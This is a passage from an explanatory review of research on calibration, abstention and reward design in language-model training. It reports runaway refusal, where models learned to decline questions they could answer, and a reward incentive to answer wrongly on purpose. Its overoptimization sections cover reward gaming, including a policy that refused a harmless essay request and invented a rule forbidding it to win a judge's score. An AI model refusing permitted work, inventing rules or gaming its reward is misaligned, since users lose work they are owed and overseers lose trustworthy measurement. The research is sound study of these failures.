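Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, and built a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points. They then tracked how likely the model was to answer 500 held-out questions of the kind it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so training had not erased the knowledge.

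A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the main run, the reward gradient was zero and the penalty gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108. All three repetitions gave consistent results.

They ran the 7-billion-parameter model only once. Offered the option to abstain, it already declined about half the questions it could answer, so it didn't start out overconfident. Its answer probability still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the probability recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The theory allows such a recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long, and the smaller model never recovered.

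The experiments used one family of models and a mixture designed to cause the problem. Other researchers have trained models with λ at 1 and reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues reply that their third condition probably didn't hold in those cases, because curated questions or retrieved documents help a model answer correctly more often. But on a hard knowledge test from 2025, at least 33 public models scored below zero with λ at 1, so the condition is plausible.

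### Applying the threshold only at deployment

Their repair takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and always reports a confidence c, and its reward is

α·y + 1 − (y − c)².

After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The expected reward has slope 2(p − c) in the reported confidence c, where p is the true probability. This slope has no factor of σ′, so it shrinks toward zero only as c approaches p.

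The weight α should be more than 1. When the report is honest, the expected reward changes with the probability p of being right at a rate of α − 1 + 2p. If α is 0, this rate is negative for any p below one half, which creates an incentive to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. If α is 1, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, the rate is positive except at p = 0, where it is zero. If α is more than 1, the rate is positive for every p.

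Che and colleagues trained on the same mixture with α at 2. In the small model, the share of questions answered at deployment rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model ended at 98 per cent of questions answered, 94 per cent accuracy and a loss of 0.05. They used a small trained layer to read confidence from the network's internal state instead of having the model state it in words. Kumaran found that stated confidence mostly follows commitment, which is a reason to test the two kinds of confidence separately.

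This arrangement also avoids the problem of strengthening a missing action, because the parcel company's clone doesn't have to produce words that the clerk never said. The clone would learn to attach a confidence of 50 per cent to "north", and the company's software would replace any reply below 75 per cent confidence with "let me check".

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an action and keeps the KL penalty, but changes the reward for abstaining. It samples several attempts at each question and uses those that give an answer to estimate whether the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Abstaining gains about 0.44 points when one answer is right and five are wrong, and loses about 0.44 when five are right and one is wrong. A Brier term also penalises confident mistakes, with confidence taken from the token probabilities. Across two models and three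 question sets, the method reduced the average calibration error by 30.8 per cent. However, if every attempt abstains, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method could at best prevent a collapse into constant abstention, not reverse one.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also tried to train a model to follow a threshold stated in the question, as Kalai and colleagues had suggested. They drew a random threshold t for each question and set the penalty for mistakes to match. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the prompt said, and it refused too much even when told to guess. They blamed this on the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

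In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues traced the failure to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the right ones count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1, whether the penalty for a mistake was 0.11 points (a target of 10 per cent) or 9 points (a target of 90 per cent). The normalised rewards depend on the target only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

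Che and colleagues had found the same effect in a policy that seldom answers. When a group contains a single answer, only the sign of its reward matters after the division. Every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1, so the threshold moves to one half, regardless of what the designers intended.

He and colleagues removed the division. This exposed a second problem, which is that the strictest targets then dominate training because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100 per cent. To fix this, the researchers multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the right decision unchanged, and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. By the end of training, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

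A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did respond to the target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent, both averaged over eight benchmarks. When told to answer everything, it was about as accurate as a model trained only for correctness. On competition mathematics, it adjusted to changes of one percentage point in the target, while a model the researchers trained with Damani and colleagues' reward stated its confidence only in steps of ten points.

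This design has the abstain action and the penalty that Che and colleagues warn about, yet it didn't collapse, probably in part because He and colleagues used a mix of targets. Averaged over those targets, a model that answers everything gains points if it is right more than about 58 per cent of the time at the start of training and 41 per cent by the end. So the third condition for collapse becomes harder to meet as training goes on.

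At 4 billion parameters, the model with prompted targets had a smaller average shortfall from the requested accuracy than the model trained with the calibration reward, but a lower overall score. At 30 billion parameters, the prompted targets did better on both measures. Neither method was reliable on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, where the larger model could answer only 8 per cent of questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average, and it would have scored higher by refusing every question.

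### The need for answers that can be checked

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing whether the answer was right. The experiments used mathematics problems and short factual questions with reference answers. The parcel company could check answers against its records, which show where each parcel was. Only the program that computes the reward needs access to those records, so the clone can learn how often it is right without seeing the clerk's screen.

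If the marking is faulty, a proper scoring rule calibrates the model to the faulty marks. Suppose the company lets customers judge the answers, and they accept 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The parcel clone is right half the time, but customers mark it right 65 per cent of the time, so it scores best by reporting 65 per cent confidence. Che and colleagues restrict their claims to marking by a program for a similar reason. The more often a language model judge gives credit for vague answers, the larger the error in the score.

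Some prompts don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines, so a good answer about mobile phones is wrong for a reason that isn't in the prompt. When someone asks for advice on a difficult letter, there is usually no reference answer to score the response against. A developer could score it with a reward model instead, but the stated confidence would then estimate how likely the response is to get a high score from that model.

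## What demonstrations and reinforcement each do to calibration in language models

Gao's argument implies two testable predictions. Training a model to clone answers it has no way of knowing should teach it to answer without knowing, and reinforcement learning should correct this if mistakes lose enough reward. Published results seem to conflict on both. Some studies find that fine-tuning on demonstrations makes models invent facts. Others find that it improves calibration, and that reinforcement learning leaves models overconfident. Most of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

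### Training on answers the model does not know

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on familiar questions and on unfamiliar ones, which the model did badly on before fine-tuning. They hypothesise that nothing in an unfamiliar question helps the model predict the answer, so the model learns one blind guess for all such questions. This guess is the distribution of responses that gives the lowest average loss over the unfamiliar training examples. This is policy averaging in which the hidden fact is the knowledge the model lacks.

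One experiment trained two models on four-option questions from MMLU. In both training sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first model's set, but in the second's they were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct option on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25 per cent for each option, and the second's moved toward 50 per cent each for B and C.

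Kang and colleagues made three training sets from TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions. The first gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second gave true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones, and the model trained on it declined more often as questions became less familiar. The third had as many "I don't know" responses as the second but assigned them to random questions, and the model trained on it declined about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. So training a model on "I don't know" responses helps only if they match what the model itself doesn't know, which is why R-Tuning tests the model before labelling anything.

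Reinforcement learning followed the same rule, except that the reward, rather than the demonstrated response, determined what the models did on unfamiliar questions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in another. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when abstaining lost 3 points and abstained when it scored 0, so reinforcement learning taught them caution only when the reward favoured it.

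Kang and colleagues found the same weakness in reward models trained to judge whether an answer was correct. The reward models learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores if all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct, and low scores if they were all wrong. High scores for unfamiliar answers would teach a language model to make things up, so the researchers trained conservative reward models that avoid overestimating. Language models trained with these wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with ordinary reward models.

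### Damage to what the model already knew

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, which is that learning new facts disturbs old ones that the network stores in a similar way. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

They asked the model each question 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and kept only the questions it always got right (known) or never got right (unknown). They then fine-tuned the model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out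 of the fine-tuning, accuracy ended at 96 per cent.

Two repairs limited the loss of accuracy. The first updated only the network's attention layers, which kept accuracy at 93 per cent but also stopped the model from learning the new facts. The second penalised the model for departing from the probabilities of an earlier version of itself. This limited the loss to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. The penalty resembles the one in reinforcement learning, except that it averages over the earlier version's probabilities instead of the new policy's. Penalising the distance between the two versions' weights didn't work, so the benefit came from keeping their outputs close.

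Ordinary training data did less harm. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real ones by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. They also tried mixtures, with 10,000 facts in each. The more closely the model's internal representation of the invented places resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot, with losses of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

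A simple model of memory explains this pattern. Let k be the network's representation of a place and u the direction in the network that stands for a country. One training step on a new place j in country a changes the score of country y for an old place h by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average country direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. The last factor is the overlap between the places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece, but learning the same about a code hardly affects Milan.

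Kaplan and colleagues argue that the codes count against the cloning account, since the model met equally many unknown facts in both cases. (A network could, however, learn to treat codes differently from names, since they look nothing alike.) The comparison is good evidence about the errors they count, but Gao's argument doesn't predict those errors. Copying a confident answer does no harm if the model knows where Milan is. The harm should appear on questions the model cannot answer, and the test set contained none. A model could keep every old fact and still invent an answer to each question outside its knowledge. Kang and colleagues studied the questions that Kaplan and colleagues left out, so both explanations can be right.

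These problems need different repairs. The penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model protects its knowledge of Milan, but doesn't train it to say "I don't know" about a place missing from its training data.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Language models produce made-up facts before any fine-tuning. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

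Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Its test consists half of valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of false ones drawn at random. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

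where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

The bound comes from adding the judge's two kinds of error. The first is accepting false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so their share of all false statements is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The second is rejecting valid statements. The training distribution gives these the same total probability, to within δ, as the model gives to everything the judge rejects. The model's total is made up of the probability it gives to the rejected false statements and the probability it gives to the rejected valid ones, which is at most |V|/|E| because each has at most 1/|E|.

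Pretraining makes δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by the same factor would improve the fit, and training would make that change. A model that fits its text well must therefore generate falsehoods wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

Birthdays are a good example because nothing about a person reveals the date, and there are 364 wrong dates for each person. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once matters because it can be used to estimate how many are missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The theorem also subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows. With a fifth of facts appearing once and δ at zero, the bound is about 8 per cent for a million training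 examples and 18 per cent for 100 million.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the result, without prompts or "I don't know" responses. They also noted that their statistical argument gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues add that errors are inevitable only for a model that must match the distribution of text. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would model human writing poorly.

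This can be read as the largest instance of Gao's account rather than a rival to it. Whoever writes an obituary knows the date of birth. A model that has never seen the obituary still puts most of its probability on dates, because people who begin a sentence about someone's birthday usually know the date. The model therefore already guesses before fine-tuning starts. Experiments can show what the demonstrations added only by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, or with one fine-tuned on other data.

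### Demonstrators who had seen the solution

In their study of self-distillation, Kim and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems both with and without the full solution provided. They kept 800 correct responses from each condition and fine-tuned the same model separately on each set.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
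| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

All 1,600 responses reached the right answer, so the fall didn't come from imitating wrong answers. But the responses differed in more than what their writer knew. Those written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, against 12,000 for the others, and contained few expressions of doubt. A model that copies short responses may fail simply because it stops working too soon.

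In a study from the same month, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed expressions of doubt without giving away the solution. They instructed each model to proceed without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 correct responses, and fine-tuned the model on them. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent, or from 24 to 13 of the 30 problems. Four smaller models also got worse, though two of them by only two problems each.

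These demonstrators knew nothing that the student didn't, so learning to write without expressing doubt can do great damage by itself. This may also explain some of the fall in the table above.

Doubt seems to help because it prompts a model to check its work, so a model can benefit from doubting often even if its doubts are poor signals of error. When the researchers cut off failed attempts and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15 per cent of the attempts recovered. But when a reasoning model questioned an earlier step with no visible mistake to prompt it, the attempt was going wrong only 24 per cent of the time, averaged over four models.

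Both studies measured whether the final answer was right, not whether the students became more confident in their wrong answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in *The Illusion of Certainty*, where each response ended with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The student learned from a copy of itself that also saw either an expert demonstration or a successful earlier attempt.

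On science questions, Qwen3-8B began with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 31 per cent. Learning from a copy of itself that saw demonstrations raised these to 0.97 and 49 per cent, and learning from a copy that saw successful attempts raised them to 0.94 and 81 per cent. Stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank each time. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that such training makes overconfidence worse.

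Confidence also became less informative in some cases. On a task using software tools, the chance that one of Qwen3-8B's right answers had strictly more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09 after the model learned from demonstrations. Another model improved on the same measure, from 0.35 to 0.50. Average confidence after this training stayed close to 1 for students from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which fits Gao's expectation that the problem would persist as models became more capable.

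It is less clear that the teacher's extra knowledge caused the miscalibration. Zhang and colleagues also trained models by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no informed teacher. In three of four comparisons, these models had higher calibration error, sometimes only slightly, than those trained with the teacher that saw successful attempts. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the error was 0.169 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.157 with that teacher.

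Their remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning in the training target but replaces the stated confidence. The student tries each question several times without the extra context, and the share it gets right becomes the new confidence. For Qwen3-8B on the tool task, this reduced the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 66 to 71 per cent. A model can thus copy someone's reasoning without copying their certainty, if the trainer can check the answers. The result doesn't show where the false certainty came from, because accurate confidence labels would correct it whatever its source.

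### Ordinary reinforcement learning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon, appears to find the opposite of what Gao predicted. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on questions with a fixed list of possible answers, using 500 training examples per task for each method. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They took the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, with calibration error in percentage points.

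| Test | Error before training | Error after fine-tuning | Error after reinforcement | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| XSTest | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 86.8% | 86.2% |

The better calibration carried over to OpenBookQA and XSTest, which were not part of the training data. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the small improvement from reinforcement learning mostly to higher accuracy, because the model's confidence stayed close to 1 on most questions.

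To find out why, they sampled 64 attempts per question from the untrained models, which reason in writing before they answer. In 95 to nearly 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and task, the model gave its final answer a probability above 0.99. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the models switched to that answer at least 92 per cent of the time, again with near-certainty. So the probability of the last token mainly reflects how clearly the written reasoning points to an answer, rather than whether the reasoning is right.

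Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated attempts to strengthen, which is the missing-action problem again. A simpler obstacle is that their reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Even if some attempts had ended with a suitable probability, they would have received the same reward as equally accurate attempts that ended in certainty.

The fine-tuned models answered immediately, without written reasoning, so the comparison changes two things at once. They also learned from an answer key, which is equivalent to a demonstrator who always knows the answer, like the parcel clerk. The clerk's clone would also do well by Yaldiz and colleagues' measure, even though it guesses. Yaldiz and colleagues' result confirms that cloning gives good predictive calibration, which is an assumption of Gao's argument.

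The models in this study were overconfident before the study trained them, whereas Kalai and colleagues describe models fresh from pretraining as well calibrated. Both can be true because Qwen3-8B had already been trained, after pretraining, to reason in writing. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning.

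Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this decline. They applied reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, to pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They measured confidence by counting how many of ten attempts at a question gave the most common answer, and they measured calibration error on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The MATH figures count a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

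| 3-billion-parameter model | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Capped penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

With the ordinary penalty, the model kept most of its calibration but lost half of the gain in mathematics. Two other reinforcement algorithms and a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. In the larger model, the calibration error was 0.089 before training, 0.145 after training without a penalty and 0.095 after training with one.

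Li and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, caps the penalty. The ordinary penalty uses log(π/π₀), which grows without limit as the base probability π₀ shrinks. Their method replaces π₀ with the mixture απ + (1 − α)π₀, so the logarithm cannot exceed log(1/α), which is about 0.22 when α is 0.8. If training raises a token's probability from one in 10,000 to 80 per cent, the logarithm is about 9 under the ordinary penalty and 0.22 under the capped one. The cap lets the model adopt reasoning steps that the base policy rarely used. It would penalise rare ways of gaming the reward just as lightly, but the experiments used problems with checkable answers, where that danger is smaller.

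They also tested encouragement and discouragement separately. Without a penalty, training only on successful attempts raised the calibration error from 0.102 to 0.19 and made the model overconfident. Training only on failures raised it to 0.242 and made the model underconfident, so that it gave even right answers with low agreement. You can't tell from the calibration error alone whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

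In the run with both signals but no penalty, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 14 points and calibration error rose by 11. The model may have been wrong more often without becoming more confident. If so, the penalty would have protected the model's knowledge at least as much as its ability to estimate whether its answers were right, much like the penalty in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

The base policy here was a pretrained model that was already fairly well calibrated. Gao's proposal instead uses a clone of human decisions as the base policy. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the base policy's faults as well as its strengths, so this result gives no reason to expect that a penalty toward an overconfident clone would improve the clone's behaviour.

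### Which findings conflict

The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration error varies between studies, mostly because of differences in accuracy. The error fell slightly in Yaldiz and colleagues' study and doubled in Li and colleagues'. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correctness alone reduced the error on the training task and raised it on other question sets. The error fell where training made the models more accurate on the test questions, and rose where accuracy fell or hardly moved. For example, a model that always states 95 per cent confidence has an error of 0.55 when it is right 40 per cent of the time and 0.30 when it is right 65 per cent of the time, although its judgement of its own answers hasn't changed. These results therefore don't show that a reward for correctness teaches a model to recognise its mistakes.

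Reinforcement learning can teach caution. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a mistake. After this training, one model's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 71 to 5 per cent of questions. It was right on only about 12 per cent of the questions it still answered. Under this reward, answering scores better on average than refusing when the chance of being right is above 10 per cent, so the model was only about as cautious as the reward required.

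The findings on demonstrations are also compatible. Kang and colleagues trained a model on true answers, and it assigned a probability of about 25 per cent to each option of an unfamiliar MMLU question. Those probabilities are calibrated, as Yaldiz and colleagues would expect. The same kind of training made the model give wrong answers to unfamiliar TriviaQA questions, because it had seen no demonstrations of declining to answer. Cloning therefore produced good predictive calibration but poor behavioural calibration. Neither study measured the confidence that models state in words.

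In one case, studies disagree about the same method and the same kind of calibration. Damani and colleagues found that adding a calibration reward lowered accuracy by under one point on their main task, while Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions by about nine points. The studies used different models and tasks, and neither result can be used to explain the other.

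The question of copied confidence also remains open because none of these studies varied only the demonstrator's knowledge. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out a similar problem in self-distillation, where the teacher's behaviour changes along with the information it receives.

### Varying only what the demonstrator knows

A better experiment would use the same model and tasks, and change only the demonstrator's knowledge. Suppose people answer questions about fictional parcels, each with a random code and stored at one of four depots. These parcels could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and random codes caused very little forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, so damaged knowledge would be unlikely to explain any errors. Only some demonstrators see the parcel's record. The researchers train a separate clone for each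 combination of what the demonstrator and the model can see, then count how often each clone asks for the record or says it has to check.

| Demonstrator sees the record | Model sees the record | If the clone copies the demonstrator's confidence | If the clone relies on its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Seldom asks | Seldom asks |
| Yes | No | Seldom asks | Usually asks |
| No | Yes | Usually asks | Seldom asks |
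| No | No | Usually asks | Usually asks |

The two middle rows distinguish the accounts. Weihs and colleagues used a similar design in navigation experiments with different ranges of sight. A language experiment would also have to keep tone and length the same, for example by giving all demonstrators the same short list of permitted replies.

One of Kim and colleagues' conditions suggests a way to isolate knowledge in longer reasoning. When they gave their model only the final write-up of a solution, without the working, its accuracy rose from 30 to 78 per cent, but its responses were only 8 per cent shorter and kept most of their expressions of doubt. Training on such responses would come much closer to isolating knowledge than training on responses a sixth as long.

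The researchers should measure the probability the clone gives each depot, the confidence it states, and whether it answers or asks. Policy averaging predicts that a clone trained on informed demonstrators, but not given the record itself, will give each depot about 25 per cent and still seldom ask.

Each clone could then go through the same reinforcement learning twice, once with a KL penalty and once without. It would gain points for right answers, gain fewer for asking, and lose points for mistakes. If the clones of informed demonstrators learned to ask only without the penalty, the penalty would be preserving the confidence they had copied. If they didn't learn to ask in either case, the likely cause would be that they asked too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, and adding a few demonstrations of asking would test that.

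## Whether staying near the clone limits reward gaming

It is hard to test whether the penalty limits gaming, because a test requires a measure of the true reward, which designers usually lack.

### One reward model as the judge of another

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this problem by using a large reward model as a substitute for the ground truth.

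1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and call it the "gold" model. Its score counts as the true reward by definition.
2. Have the gold model, instead of people, choose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices.
4. Clone a policy from human demonstrations, train it by reinforcement learning against a proxy, and track both scores.

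The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the policy from the clone. The gain in gold score over the clone followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants. (This β is not the penalty weight.) Larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their curves peaked later and higher.

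The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of βd. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 20 nats, 1.8 points above the clone, and the gain would fall back to zero by 148 nats. Whatever the constants, the curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. It is fairly flat near the top, so a policy at twice the best divergence loses only 8 per cent of the gain. A developer therefore needs to know only roughly where the peak is, but cannot locate it from the proxy score.

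Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several, so a good fit is only modest evidence for it. They tested a similar formula more strictly on a simpler method, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than this method to achieve a similar gain, so the same number of nats can correspond to different amounts of gaming under different methods.

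### A penalty compared with an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then varied its weight in a separate set of runs. Whatever the weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the clone. The penalty made a run settle closer to the clone, which a developer could also achieve by stopping an unpenalised run early.

At any given divergence from the clone, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. This makes sense, because the optimum for each penalty weight is the policy with the highest proxy reward at that distance, and the objective doesn't include the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm already slowed the policy's drift from the clone by limiting the size of each update.

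The penalty therefore limits gaming compared with letting training continue, but in these experiments it did no better than stopping training at the same distance from the clone. Lambert, in his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, says instead that a stronger penalty reduces gaming at a given KL distance, but he cites no experiment that compares the penalty with early stopping.

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with gpt-oss-120b, a much more capable language model, as the gold judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a smaller judge, with penalty weights of 0 (no penalty), 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gaming, as measured by the gold judge, was similar at all five weights.

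Liu and colleagues also found that their experimental design can't detect gaming that fools the gold judge. When the smaller judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, the trained policies also did well with the gold judge, but their responses were often useless. One policy refused to write a short essay on good habits, invented a usage rule that forbade such essays, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct, which the gold judge accepted. On a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, above several much stronger models. Liu and colleagues tested the penalty only with judges that didn't reason, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented this gaming.

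### Gaming without a separate reward model

Some methods train directly on people's preferences between responses. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rearranges the formula for the penalised optimum so that the reward becomes

r(a) = β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] + a constant,

where β is again the penalty weight. Training then adjusts the policy so that this quantity is higher for the preferred response in each pair. There is no second network to fool, and the KL penalty is part of the formula.

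In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven penalty weights each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. As with the gold curve, quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the base policy. With weak penalties, quality usually peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

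The formula from 2022 fitted these results well, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. So a decline is not inevitable, but removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent it.

Reward gaming may depend on more than distance from the clone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines training in k stages, resetting the base policy to the latest policy at the start of each stage. In theory, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k stages give exp(kr/β), the same result as one stage with a penalty weight of β/k. The proxy rewards in the experiment roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The true reward can therefore depend on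 the route training takes as well as the optimum it is heading for.

### Rewards that only pass or fail an answer

When a program only accepts or rejects each answer, all accepted answers earn the same reward. The odds formula for the penalised optimum then implies that any two accepted answers keep the relative odds the clone gave them. If 95 per cent of the clone's accepted answers are honest solutions and 5 per cent are tricks, the optimal policy gets more answers accepted, but 5 per cent of those are still tricks.

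Staying near the clone helps if unpenalised training would favour the tricks, and hurts if it would favour the honest solutions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports both cases. In one setting, training had reduced the share of tricks, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 undid this and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. In another, the share of tricks reached 100 per cent, so the base policy's mix of tricks and honest solutions would have been much better.

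*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar point about rewards in general. If the base policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward's faults. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy with little information about the true reward can improve on the starting policy, if the designers choose it well and limit the optimisation enough. The proof shows that such a proxy exists, but a particular company may not have found one.

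### Rare responses with enormous scores

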